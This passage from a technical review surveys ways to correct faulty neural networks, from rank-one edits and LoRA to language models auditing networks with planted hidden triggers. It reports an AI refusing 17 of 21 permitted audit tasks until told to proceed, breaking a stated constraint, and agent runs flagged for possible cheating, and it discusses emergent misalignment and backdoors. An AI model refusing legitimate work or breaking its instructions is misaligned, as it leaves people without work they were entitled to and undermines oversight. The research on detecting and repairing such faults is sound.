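$S$ is the set of positions in the snowy patch, $f$ is the layer and $d$ is the main direction of the keys. The update has rank one, so each of its rows is a multiple of the same vector and the software only has to find the multiples, $\Lambda$. The matrix $C$ summarizes the keys that the layer normally receives, and its inverse reduces the update's effect on them.

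For a single key and a layer that only computes weighted sums, the solution is

$$W'=W+(v^*-Wk^*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}k^*}.$$

Suppose that $W$ leaves its input unchanged, the key for snow is (1, 1) and the value for road is (3, 1). Normal keys vary mostly along the first axis, so let $C$ have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The update then adds 0.4 times the first input and 1.6 times the second to the first output. The key for snow now gives (3, 1), as intended, and the common key (1, 0) gives (1.4, 0) instead of (1, 0). Without $C$, the common key would have given (2, 0).

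The edit improved accuracy on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow, but fine-tuning on the same pair of images did not. After the edit, accuracy on 246 ordinary test images that contained snow fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net loss of three images. Santurkar and colleagues also corrected a CLIP model that classified household objects as iPods when someone stuck the word "iPod" on them. Mapping the word to a blank area fixed all the errors on their six test photographs. Fine-tuning the later layers fixed many of them but also did damage, such as making the model associate the word with the class of the training image.

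For the bone-age network, the pair would be a tagged X-ray and a copy with the tag painted over. The method doesn't use class labels, so nobody would need to supply the child's bone age. Someone would still need to choose which layer to edit. In a large synthetic test, Santurkar and colleagues did this by trying several layers and comparing the results on validation images.

Rank-one edits occasionally do severe damage to a model's general performance. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) used ROME, a version of the method for facts in language models, to teach GPT2-XL that China is in Antarctica. The edit raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, 50-fold. The size of the update was about a thousand times outside its usual range. Earlier work had traced such collapses to the denominator in the formula above, and to prompts that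 begin with a one-token subject. A revised version of ROME avoids this case. Engineers can catch others by checking the size of an update before applying it.

### Retraining on corrected examples

Retraining is the most familiar correction, and its success depends heavily on the training examples. *ContextLift* (2026) deals with language models that give harmful answers only in a certain context, such as medical questions. Adding general safety data can't break the link between the context and the harmful answers, because none of the added examples pair that context with a good answer. The standard remedy is to add counterfactual examples, which pair the cue with the other label, such as tagged X-rays of older children.

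Retraining every layer lets the network learn features it lacked, but it can also cause unintended changes in behaviour. In Santurkar and colleagues' synthetic tests, fine-tuning on a few altered images from one class corrected errors in that class, but in other classes it typically caused more errors than it fixed.

Retraining only the last layer, as MID and Clarify do, takes much less compute. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) cites a paper by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson that called this method sufficient for robustness to shortcuts. The method can work because a network that relies on the tag may still compute useful features of the bones. Retraining on balanced examples can then shift the output layer's weight from the tag to those features. But if the earlier layers don't distinguish open growth plates from closed ones, no choice of output weights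 can recover the difference. The tag also stays in the activations, so later retraining on unbalanced data can bring the shortcut back.

Training a band of layers falls between these two. Most recent studies do this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 addition has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Removing the additions restores the original network exactly.

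### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

Some faults appear only when a company fine-tunes an existing model for a new task. In emergent misalignment, for example, a language model trained to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the direction for an unwanted concept from the activations throughout fine-tuning, so training can't reduce the loss by relying on that concept.

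Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, raise two objections. Someone must already have identified the concept, and removing it completely may hurt the task if the original model used it legitimately. Their alternative, GRASP, trains twice. The first run is ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, and in each layer the software finds the single pattern $uv^{\top}$ that accounts for most of the change in the weights. It then discards this run and starts again, removing that pattern from every gradient $g$:

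$$g \leftarrow g-\langle g,\,uv^{\top}\rangle\,uv^{\top}.$$

With GRASP, the model keeps whatever it already encoded along the pattern but learns nothing new there. The method assumes that the shortcut changes the weights in the same way in every example, while the more varied task changes them in many ways. In a model with 32 billion weights, GRASP removed all the misalignment caused by training on insecure code and kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's task performance. In a much smaller model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold. If the real task dominates the change in the weights, GRASP would block the task instead of the shortcut, so a reviewer should inspect the pattern first.

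*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) penalises increases in the activation of selected autoencoder features during fine-tuning, without removing the features. They are chosen because adjusting them can cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned one. If a feature's activation rises from 2 to 5, the penalty is 3² = 9; if it falls to 1, there is no penalty. On average across six kinds of bad advice or code, the method reduced misalignment by 93% and performance on the intended task by about 4%. Misalignment could return with prolonged training, apparently through other features or layers.

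### Editing stored examples

Some systems keep part of what they have learned in a list of examples, which people can edit directly. Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026), in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, use PatchCore, a system that inspects manufactured products. A frozen image network describes each photograph as 784 patches, and a memory bank stores patches from normal products. The score of a new image depends on its most unusual patch:

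$$s(x)=\max_{p}\;\frac19\sum_{m\in N_9(p)}\lVert p-m\rVert,$$

where $N_9(p)$ holds the nine stored patches nearest to patch $p$. If the score reaches a threshold, the system flags the product as defective.

When an inspector marks a flagged product as normal, the software adds the product's patches to the bank. Similar products then score lower, without any training. A novelty gate admits only patches farther from the bank than a typical normal patch.

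Abbas and colleagues tested this on 15 kinds of product, using the dataset's labels in place of an inspector. When the bank started with only ten normal photographs, corrections improved results for 12 of the 15 and significantly worsened none. For metal nuts, the AUROC on images not used in the corrections rose from 0.677 to 0.927, compared with 0.900 for an uncorrected bank built from the full training set. When the bank started with the full training set, ungated corrections significantly improved results for four kinds of product and worsened them for four. The gate preserved the four improvements and left only metal grids significantly worse.

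The method corrects false alarms but not missed defects. Removing stored patches near a missed defect had almost no effect. When the researchers instead targeted the patch that had set the score, AUROC in one toothbrush test fell from 0.81 to about 0.55, because the same stored patches also represented normal products. Mistakes by the inspector could also do harm. Marking one defective product as normal could add up to 784 patches to a bank that holds 78 when built from ten photographs. Engineers should save the bank before each session, because the software discards random patches once the bank reaches its maximum size.

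An ordinary classifier such as the bone-age network has no memory bank, so this option is available only if the developers chose a design with one at the start.

### Whether locating a fault shows where to edit

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether engineers should edit the part of a network that produces the fault, using facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights.

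The researchers use causal tracing to find where the model stores a fact. Asked where the Space Needle is, a model might answer "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the words "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the probability returns. If it rises to 0.47, those layers have a tracing effect of about 0.5. They then edit the fact with ROME at various layers to see whether edits work better where the tracing effect is larger.

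Across 652 facts, a stronger tracing effect at a layer did not predict more successful editing there. The correlation was −0.13 at ROME's usual layer and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These two percentages exaggerate the result somewhat. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Other experiments in the study left more variation to explain. Across several editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Hase and colleagues suggest that changing one layer can override information the model has built up in others, so the layer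 where tracing finds the information may not be the best one to change.

Tracing can point to different layers depending on how a fact is phrased. Benz and colleagues (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT2-XL with three different phrasings and got layers 16, 12 and 20. They chose these examples by hand, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that tracing identified roughly the right region. Edits worked best in the early to middle layers, at the last word of the subject, which overlapped with the traced site but did not match it exactly. Park and Jo therefore chose the layers by measuring the success of edits directly.

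Where a change is made in the network matters. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained LoRA adapters in the early, middle, late or all layers of Llama-3.1-8B. For new facts, training late layers scored 42.7 percentage points higher than training early ones on questions that required the model to generalise, and late layers also gave better results than early ones in all five models tested. For rules of behaviour, training late layers was slightly better for teaching the action, but training middle layers was 22 points better for teaching the model to withhold it when it didn't apply. Training all layers gave the best overall results on behaviour.

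This supports choosing the site carefully, but the study did not use causal tracing or ablation to predict the best one. It also suggests the best site depends on the kind of change. Park and Jo's edits to existing facts worked best in early to middle layers, while LoRA learned new facts best in late layers.

### Needless questions from language-model agents

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) traces one fault from a supervisor's complaint to changes in the weights. The agents receive a short request, such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and a list of three items. They must either act on an item or ask one question. Scenarios come in pairs with the same request but different items, so the request is clear in one and ambiguous in the other. Four of the models asked a needless question on 84% to 90% of clear requests, and Phi-4 did so on 36%.

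A fixed rule replaced the human supervisor. The rule had access to the item each request meant, and it marked needless questions and supplied the right action. An independent annotator judged 60 cases without seeing the answers, and Cohen's kappa between the annotator and the rule was 0.90.

The researchers trained a linear classifier on these labels to predict, from the activations just before the reply, whether the model would ask a question. The classifier's weights defined a direction, and the researchers changed the activations only along that direction. If the activations averaged 6 along it before needless questions and 2 before direct actions, the mild change would set the value along it to 2 and the strong change would set it to −2. They chose the layer using training cases and tested each model once on new cases.

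| Model | Depth of the chosen layer | Questions turned into actions, strong change | Mild change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78% | 97% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 81% | 83% | 12% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 66% | 72% | 20% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 55% | 95% | 16% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 100% | 75% |

Random directions at the same layers changed no answers, but the researchers tried them only with the mild procedure, so they are a fair comparison only for the last column. The direction has a real effect even there, but the figures of 72% to 100% have no equally strong control. The five models are also a selected group, because the study required models that sometimes asked and sometimes acted on clear requests, and 8 of the 13 families considered did not qualify.

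A second classifier used the activations to predict whether the request was ambiguous. In every family except Phi-4, it usually predicted "clear" even when the model went on to ask a needless question. Changing the activations along this classifier's direction hardly affected the replies of the two models tested. Training these models to recognise ambiguity better would therefore target something that already works. The classifier was less certain when Phi-4 asked needless questions, so such training might help that model.

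### Correcting the questions at runtime

The runtime correction acts only if one of the two classifiers indicates that the request is clear and the other indicates that the model is about to ask a clarifying question. It then changes the activations once, just before the reply, and the model continues normally. Unlike the conditional projection in R-ClArC, this correction depends on whether the planned response suits the input.

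On Qwen, total failures in three runs of 200 new requests each fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. An instruction not to ask unnecessary questions instead raised the number of times a simulated supervisor stepped in, from 67, 65 and 72 to 80, 66 and 82.

The study also measures the supervisor's burden,

$$B=\frac{W+2I}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of requests, $W$ the number the supervisor watched and $I$ the number of interventions. A supervisor who watches 100 of 200 requests and steps in 60 times has a burden of 1.1. The gated correction reduced the burden by 73%, 91% and 87%. These figures depend partly on which requests the simulated supervisor happens to watch, so the failure counts are more reliable. A person who judged 60 shuffled cases from before and after the correction, without knowing which were which, counted 81% fewer interventions, compared with 87% by the rule.

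The correction increased the number of cases in which Qwen acted on an ambiguous request without asking, from 8, 6 and 5 to 11, 8 and 9. Delivering the wrong draft is usually worse than asking a needless question, but the burden formula counts them equally.

On Gemma, the direction learned from the supervisor's labels lowered the burden by 63%. With the same gate, a direction found by comparing activations under instructions to always ask and to never ask lowered it by 89%. Engineers building such a correction should probably spend more effort on the gate than on finding the perfect direction.

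### Training the located layers or all of them

To put the correction into the weights, Zavattari and colleagues trained two LoRA adapters per model on the same data. The data combined the supervisor's corrections with the model's own replies from cases that needed none. One adapter covered only a band of layers around the located site, while the other covered all layers, which amounts to ordinary imitation of the corrections. To pass, a model had to need at most half as many interventions, halve the burden, and lose no more than 10 of about 100 legitimate questions and 5 points on a general test.

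| Model | Located layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Passed 3 of 3 runs | Failed 3 of 3: lost 11 to 14 legitimate questions |
| Gemma-2-2B | Failed its only run: never asked | Passed its only run |
| OLMo-3-7B | Failed 3 of 3: lost 12 to 15 legitimate questions | Passed 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Failed 3 of 3: lost 51 to 92 legitimate questions | Passed 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | Passed 1 of 3 | Passed 3 of 3 |

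Local training clearly did better on Qwen, where it reduced the burden by 84% to 86%. But the study did not compare it with training an equally narrow band elsewhere in Qwen, so the advantage could come from training fewer weights rather than the right ones. Phi-4's result was mixed partly because of the burden measure. Its burden started low and consisted mostly of watching, which falls slowly. Local training still removed 61% to 91% of Phi-4's failures.

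A correction can fail when too few layers are trained, as happened with Gemma. With three of its 26 layers trained, the model couldn't learn the corrections. With 8 to 12, it learned never to ask clarifying questions. It learned to ask them when the request was ambiguous only when 18 layers were trained. An audit set made up only of needless questions would have given the model with 8 to 12 trained layers a perfect score.

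Zavattari and colleagues tried to predict which approach would work best. Their first rule used the angle between the direction for asking and the direction derived from the always-ask and never-ask instructions. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in Qwen, where local training worked, and much closer in Gemma, where it failed. They were also nearly perpendicular in OLMo, but local training failed there. The researchers then added depth to the rule, because OLMo's site had first appeared near the middle of the network, at 53%. For Phi-4, the first rule predicted that local training would pass every test, and the revised rule predicted that it would lose too many legitimate questions. In the first run, local training kept enough legitimate questions but reduced the burden by only 28%. Both predictions were wrong, and the researchers stopped looking for a third rule. A later run of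 Phi-4 passed every test, as the first rule had predicted, so a single run is weak evidence for or against either rule.

Together with Hase and colleagues' result, this suggests a narrower use for localisation. An experiment that changes activations at a site shows what that change will do at runtime, but not what the network will learn from training the weights there.

### Causes outside the weights

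Zavattari and colleagues first set out to study a fault other than needless questions. In 45% to 67% of cases, three models asked a legitimate question, received the answer, and then asked again. The software around the model caused this by leaving the agent's own question out of the text it saw next. Once the software included the question, the fault disappeared in both models tested with the change.

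Editing the weights might have hidden this bug, for example by training the models never to ask a second question, even when one was necessary. The same symptom can also come from the weights. After training on the corrections in all its layers, Qwen repeated answered questions in 9 to 15 of 100 cases, although its earlier questions were in the input. The researchers could not tell these causes apart by observing the behaviour, but they could by making a simple change to the input.

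Image networks can have similar faults. If the bone-age network fails on X-rays from one hospital, the software may be cropping the wrist or scaling the brightness incorrectly. An engineer can check by looking at the exact images the network receives.

### An order of decisions

Zavattari and colleagues suggest starting with the software around the model, then trying an instruction, a gated runtime correction and finally a change to the weights. This order begins with fixes that are reversible and take few resources, and moves to ones that take more. A practitioner could follow the steps below, which add the other options.

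1. Check the input, the labels and the surrounding software. Repeat the failure with complete and correct inputs, and continue only if it remains.
2. If the network takes instructions, try one and count the failures before and after, since an instruction can make them worse.
3. If the system compares inputs with stored examples, correct the store.
4. For a classifier, retrain the last layer on balanced examples. If worst-group accuracy recovers, the earlier layers already compute what the task needs.
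5. If the fault needs a quick or temporary fix, correct it at runtime with a gate. This takes enough labeled cases to fit the direction and the gate. Zavattari and colleagues collected 300 pairs of scenarios per run, more than most audit sets contain.
6. If the network should treat one cue as another, such as a tag as blank background, try a rank-one edit at several layers. Choose the layer by its results on the validation part of the audit set.
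7. If the behaviour depends on context, train the located layers and all layers on the same corrections, several times each. Include cases where the old behaviour was right, and keep the version that preserves them. If only one version is affordable, the five-family results favour training all layers.
8. If the fault comes from fine-tuning, go back to the model saved before it. Add counterfactual examples to the data or block the concept, then fine-tune again.

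## Language models as auditors and repairers of small networks

Besides proposing annotations and judging features, language models can attempt a whole repair. In weight-space programming, a language model receives a network's raw weights and a description of what the network should do. It then identifies the fault and writes new weights without a training loop.

### The first report

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026) introduced the term "weight-space programming" on 2 November. One network in the study controlled a simulated car that had to back up before jumping over a strip, and it had failed in all 256 test episodes. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the network's 171,664 weights and a recording of one failure. Astra changed 6,073 of the weights in a single reply, without running any code. The edited network succeeded in all 1,024 episodes of a new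 test, though *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) points out that this is one task and one edit.

Astra was less successful at reading the weights of a language model with 270 million of them. One of two copies of the model had learned to agree with whatever its user said, and in four attempts Astra could not tell which one from the weights alone. When Astra could also see which words each copy drew on in texts that Astra chose, it picked the right copy in all three pairs tested, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

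In the report's best-known result, Astra raised the score of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of its weights. Honnibal (2026) notes in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that Astra used more than the weights in this experiment, since it also wrote Python programs and ran the model on practice problems. The edit stopped the model from repeating itself until it ran out of space, but added no mathematical ability. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, did the same job with a standard optimisation method that took a few minutes and changed an eighth as many weights.

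### Planted faults in radiotherapy networks

The car doesn't show how often a language model finds a fault, or whether it leaves sound networks alone. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, tested both. They trained small networks to screen requests for radiotherapy of the head and neck. Each request consists of eight numbers, mostly radiation doses in gray (Gy), and the network sends it either to automated planning or to a physicist. A written protocol requires a physicist if at least one of four rules applies:

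- A: the dose that the target must receive is above the maximum allowed anywhere in it.
- B: too much of the jawbone lies inside the target to respect the jaw's dose limit.
- C: the limit for the spinal cord is lower than the patient's anatomy allows.
- D: the request names a structure that is missing from the patient's file.

Suppose a request specifies at least 66.5 Gy in 95% of the target and at most 53.1 Gy in the jaw. The target measures 150 cubic centimetres, of which 15.3 are jawbone. At most 5% of the target, or 7.5 cubic centimetres, may receive less than 66.5 Gy, so at least 7.8 cubic centimetres of jawbone must receive that dose or more. No plan can meet both goals, so rule B applies. In the faulty training data, rule B applied only when rule A did too. A network could therefore get every training case right by checking only rule A and ignoring the jaw. The networks trained on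 these data missed every request to which only rule B applied.

Nusrat and Nusrat hid each of the four rules behind another in this way, in three networks per rule. In three more networks, they shifted the threshold of rule C by 3 Gy. Another three had a hidden trigger and learned to ignore a missing structure when the target measured between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. The last three had no planted fault. Each of the 21 networks had 433 parameters, counting both weights and biases (the constants that units add to their weighted sums).

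The auditor, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, received the protocol, the meaning of each input and the printed weights. It had no data and could not run code. It had to say whether the network followed the protocol, describe the requests the network got wrong, and return the smallest set of changes that would correct the network. The researchers tested each claim and repair on about 420,000 requests. The last two columns list the three networks of each kind in order.

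| Planted fault | Fault named | Parameters changed | Correct decisions made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A hidden | 3 of 3 | 3, 3, 39 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Rule B hidden | 3 of 3 | 21, 24, 53 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Rule C hidden | 3 of 3 | 5, 4, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Rule D hidden | 3 of 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Rule C shifted by 3 Gy | 3 of 3 | 3, 1, 2 | 2, 18, 0 |
| Hidden trigger | 1 of 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 1,181, 0, 0 |
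| None | | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 2,018 |

Opus named the broken rule in 16 of the 18 faulty networks, and its edits removed all 16 faults, changing a median of 3 parameters. It also repaired four larger networks, with 1,377 or 4,801 parameters, in which rule B was hidden.

The shifted threshold shows how a network's weights can reveal a fault. A unit that detects rule C computes

$$\max\!\Big(0,\; w\,\frac{\text{lowest possible dose}-\text{limit}}{10}+b\Big),$$

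so it switches on when the limit is $-10b/w$ Gy too low. With $w=2$ and $b=-0.5$, that happens at 2.5 Gy, and the unit overlooks a limit that is only 1 Gy too low. Changing $b$ to 0 corrects it. Opus calculated such switch-on points, and its repairs of this fault changed only the biases of one to three units.

Simple scripts found the same faults, except for the trigger. When a network ignores a rule, its first-layer weights on that rule's inputs are weak, and a script that looked for the weakest inputs identified the hidden rule in all 20 networks that had one. A second script found the three shifted thresholds, which the first had missed. The researchers wrote both scripts knowing what kind of fault to look for, whereas Opus had to work that out. Opus used the weights to do so. When it received only the protocol, it guessed rule B and predicted the wrong kind of error in all three attempts.

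### False alarms and missed faults

Opus did worse on healthy networks. It audited five, including two from a pilot study, and cleared only two without being forced to answer. It cleared a third when the researchers cut its reasoning short and demanded a verdict, which it called tentative. When forced to answer on the fourth, it reported a fault that didn't exist, and its repair made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. It never reached a verdict on the fifth. A safety filter interrupted five of the eight audits of healthy networks, so the set-up explains part of this. Clearing a network is also harder than reporting a fault, because the auditor has to establish that all the units together give the right answer for every input, rather than find one unit that behaves wrongly.

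False alarms matter more when most networks are healthy. Suppose a hospital audits 100 networks, 10 of them faulty. At the rates in this study, Opus would find about 9 of the faulty networks and raise false alarms on 18 of the 90 healthy ones, so two in three alarms would be false. The study had only five healthy networks, far too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well. Nusrat and Nusrat advise against accepting forced verdicts at all. Following that advice would have prevented the study's one false alarm but left three of the five healthy networks without a verdict.

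Opus found one of the three hidden triggers. For another of these networks, it reported a problem with rule B that didn't exist, and its edit caused 1,181 new errors, all of them requests that should have gone to a physicist. It said the third network followed the protocol. Opus also missed a fault that nobody had planted. In the four pilot networks with rule B hidden, about a quarter of the requests whose only problem was a missing structure also went to automated planning. Opus reported the fault in rule B each time but never mentioned this one.

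### How the edits compare with testing and fine-tuning

This protocol can be written exactly in a few lines of code, and testing the networks against that code exposed every fault. Running all 21 networks on about 400,000 requests took 0.4 seconds. Healthy networks made at most 3 errors, those with a trigger made 354 to 473, and the rest made more than 10,000. In black-box testing, Opus saw no weights but could try up to 150 requests of its own. This was also faster than reading the weights. In two to three minutes per network, Opus found one example of each hidden rule and of the shifted threshold, but only one trigger in three.

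Fine-tuning on 200,000 correctly labeled requests repaired all 18 faulty networks, including those with triggers, in about 3 seconds each. It typically introduced 3 new errors, but it changed at least 432 of the 433 parameters. A physicist can read a repair that changes only three parameters, and such a repair leaves the rest of the network as the hospital approved it.

Opus often made its repairs in parts of the network unrelated to the fault. In the pilot networks, it built the missing check for rule B from twelve units, eleven of which had been active on fewer than 3% of requests. When the researchers fine-tuned only the edited units, the nearly inactive ones learned nothing, because an inactive unit passes back no gradient. This fits Hase and colleagues' finding that the place to edit a behaviour need not be where tracing locates it.

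Some edits used weights as large as 20 million. Many systems run networks in 16-bit arithmetic, where the largest number is 65,504, and every edit with a weight of 100,000 or more failed there. In all but one of these cases, the network's score became undefined. Only a score above zero sends a request to a physicist, so the network then sent every request to automated planning. Engineers therefore need to test a repair in the arithmetic the deployed network will use.

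### Reading the weights or computing with the network

Opus worked without a calculator, so its difficulties might have come from arithmetic rather than the weights. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, separated these two possible causes. They trained networks on simulated patients to predict death within a month of a brain haemorrhage, and planted relationships such as a laboratory value that raises the risk only above 6. GPT-6 Astra worked under three conditions: with the printed weights and no tools, with a calculator that held the weights, or with a calculator that returned only the network's predictions.

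Without tools, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights. At 3,457 weights, it still found the threshold in all three runs, but found a relationship between two laboratory values in only one of three. According to its output, it could not carry out the calculations it had planned, and instead described the network's behaviour around one typical patient. With a calculator, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. In 12 of the 39 successful runs, it had only the network's predictions, so a hospital could commission such an audit without the vendor disclosing the weights.

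For the audit, Liu and Yang trained a network on records that omitted some deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families take dying patients home. The network's log-odds of death for this group were 1.6 too low, enough to lower a predicted risk of 40% to 12%. Given a calculator, Astra found the group in all six runs, with almost exactly the right boundaries, and raised one false alarm in six runs on an unbiased network. Without tools but with detailed instructions, it found the group in two of three runs. A script that searched combinations of patient characteristics found the group in under a second, but it put the age boundary at 70 instead of 65, and the researchers had designed the search knowing what sort of group to expect.

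Only repair requires the weights, and Astra did it less well. When it had to find the group itself without tools, it corrected the wrong patients in all three runs. The table shows attempts in which the instructions named the group. All figures are in log-odds.

| Repair | Change in the group | Average change for other patients | Bias left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra without tools, asked to remove the bias | 1.24 to 1.40 | 0.07 to 0.09 | 0.20 to 0.37 |
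| Astra with a calculator, asked to add exactly 1.6 | 1.48 to 1.49 | 0.20 to 0.21 | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.20 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Script that adds a detector for the group | 1.51 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The script took 0.2 seconds and changed 29 of the 209 parameters. For these networks, then, a language model is most useful before anyone knows what the fault is, because ordinary code does about as well once a person can describe it.

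### What is left for the human reviewer

Somebody still has to write the specification, and small gaps in it matter. When instructed in one sentence to answer the request, Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, often because the prompt didn't say what to compare the predicted risks with. Adding a paragraph that told it to choose a defensible option and continue ended the refusals. But when Liu and Yang then asked it to raise the group's log-odds by exactly 1.6 and leave everyone else unchanged, it added 0.8 for every patient. The network's output varies smoothly with age, so it can't jump at 65, and being off by 0.8 for everyone gives the smallest possible maximum error. A reviewer would have to state how much error is acceptable and for whom. Even with a tolerance in the prompt, Astra broke the rule against adding units in two of three runs when it had no calculator.

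The reviewer also has to check the claims. Nusrat and Nusrat required each claim to be stated as a condition on the inputs, so that they could draw matching requests and count the errors. Of the 49 claims, 37 were right, 8 were partly right, and 4 were wrong. All 4 wrong claims attributed errors to rule B, the most complicated rule in the protocol.

Deciding that nothing needs repair takes knowledge of the field. In networks with nothing planted, Astra listed three to eight "unexpected" relationships per run. These were real but small irregularities left by training, and a clinician would have to judge whether any could affect a patient. Some requested repairs are impossible because the network never learned what the repair depends on. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) mixed such requests with ones that were only difficult, and three Claude models told them apart no better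 than chance.

### Why larger networks are different

Each printed weight takes up about ten characters, so the bone-age network, a ResNet-50 with more than 20 million weights, would fill over 200 million. Astra's unaided reading was already unreliable at 3,457 weights. A calculator removes that limit, but other differences remain.

In the clinical networks, every first-layer weight belongs to a named quantity, such as the dose limit for the jaw. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) found in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* that Astra relies heavily on such names. They trained networks on new games in which each input stood for one kind of object in one square of a board. From the weights, Astra worked out where things were but mostly missed the rules. In a game of hitting moles, it found all nine holes but wrongly inferred that the player caught a mole by stepping on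 it. An image network provides fewer such clues because its first-layer filters slide across the whole picture, so no weight belongs to the hospital tag or the wrist.

Faults in larger networks may also be spread over many units, whereas every hidden rule and shifted threshold that Opus found was visible in single units. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the printed weights of two 190-million-weight language models, one of which produced gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra picked out the faulty model in 10 of 10 runs when the fault was learned throughout training, and in 7 of 10, which could be luck, when it came from a little extra training at the end. Astra never identified the keyword or the gibberish, so a reviewer would have had no specific claim to test and nothing to repair.

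Repairs of language models in *WeightBench* mostly failed or damaged other abilities, even though the agents could analyse the weights with code. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.40 out of 1 on the repair tasks and 0.83 on writing networks from scratch. These scores are lower bounds, because runs that an automatic check flagged for possible cheating counted as zero until someone reviewed them.

Specifying the correct answers is a further obstacle. Nusrat and Nusrat could label hundreds of thousands of test requests automatically because four inequalities determine the correct answer in every case. No such formula gives a child's bone age from the pixels of an X-ray, so a radiologist would have to supply the correct answers one image at a time.

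## Checking that the correction worked and did no other harm

A corrected network can get every flagged example right and still be worse than before. Engineers should therefore test it on progressively broader sets of examples:

| Check on the bone-age network | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Flagged examples: the tagged X-rays of older children behind the correction | The network still answers "pre-puberty", or switches to another wrong class |
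| Fresh examples of the same fault: tagged X-rays of other older children | Accuracy rises on the old X-rays but hardly at all on these |
| Similar examples that were right: tagged pre-puberty hands, or X-rays with other small bright shapes | Right answers become wrong, for instance because the network now overlooks the small bone that appears beside the thumb around puberty |
| General performance: ordinary test X-rays | Overall accuracy falls, or stays level while one class gets worse |
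| Shifted data: X-rays from another hospital | The network ignores the "MGH" tag but relies on the other hospital's tag |

Each check also needs results from the original network for comparison. This matters most for shifted data, where accuracy may be low for reasons unrelated to the correction.

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, show that a correction can pass the first check and still add failures elsewhere. They trained small networks to sort lists of up to six numbers, a task with only 19,530 possible inputs, so they could test every one. A network that scored 100% on a sample of lists turned six 3s into a 1 and five 3s. The researchers then retrained five networks with extra lists in which one number was repeated many times. All five then sorted every list of six identical numbers correctly, but the average number of failures over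 all inputs rose from 11.0 to 47.8. A random test of 300 lists would have about an even chance of missing all of these failures.

Testing a repaired network on new examples often shows that the repair was only partial. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes a set of 43 attempts by GPT-6 Astra to repair networks by rewriting their weights. The model never ran a repaired network before submitting it. Of the 31 repairs that failed, 22 had removed only part of the damage.

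For general performance, counts can be more informative than percentages. In *RepTran*, Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) select suspicious weights in the last block of an image network and adjust them with an evolutionary search. Their most successful repair on CIFAR-100 corrected 95.2% of the target errors in the test set and broke 0.9% of the previously correct answers. But the test set contained 21 target errors and about 9,118 correct answers, so the repair corrected 20 and broke about 82. Unless it also corrected enough other errors to make up the difference, it made the network less accurate overall. That may be acceptable if the target error is dangerous, but whoever makes that decision needs to know the counts.

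### Where the corrected errors go

A network with more than two possible answers can replace one mistake with another. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, September 2026) presents SAKIKO, a procedure that checks for this. It corrects language models that can use tools, such as a flight search. Before acting, the model must choose whether to answer directly, ask for missing information, decline, or call a tool. Each case in the main benchmark, When2Call, offers four complete replies, one for each action, and the reply the model scores highest counts as its choice.

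1. Count the model's errors on training cases by the right action and the chosen one, and pick a frequent combination. In the main tests, the model called a tool when it should have declined.
2. Train a linear classifier, called the router, to detect this error from the model's activations.
3. Use gradients to find a direction that raises the score of the right action relative to the wrong one. Whenever the router detects the error, run the model again and add a fixed amount of this direction at an earlier layer.
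4. Record where every decision ends up, including those that were right before.
5. Accept the correction only if it meets ten conditions set in advance.

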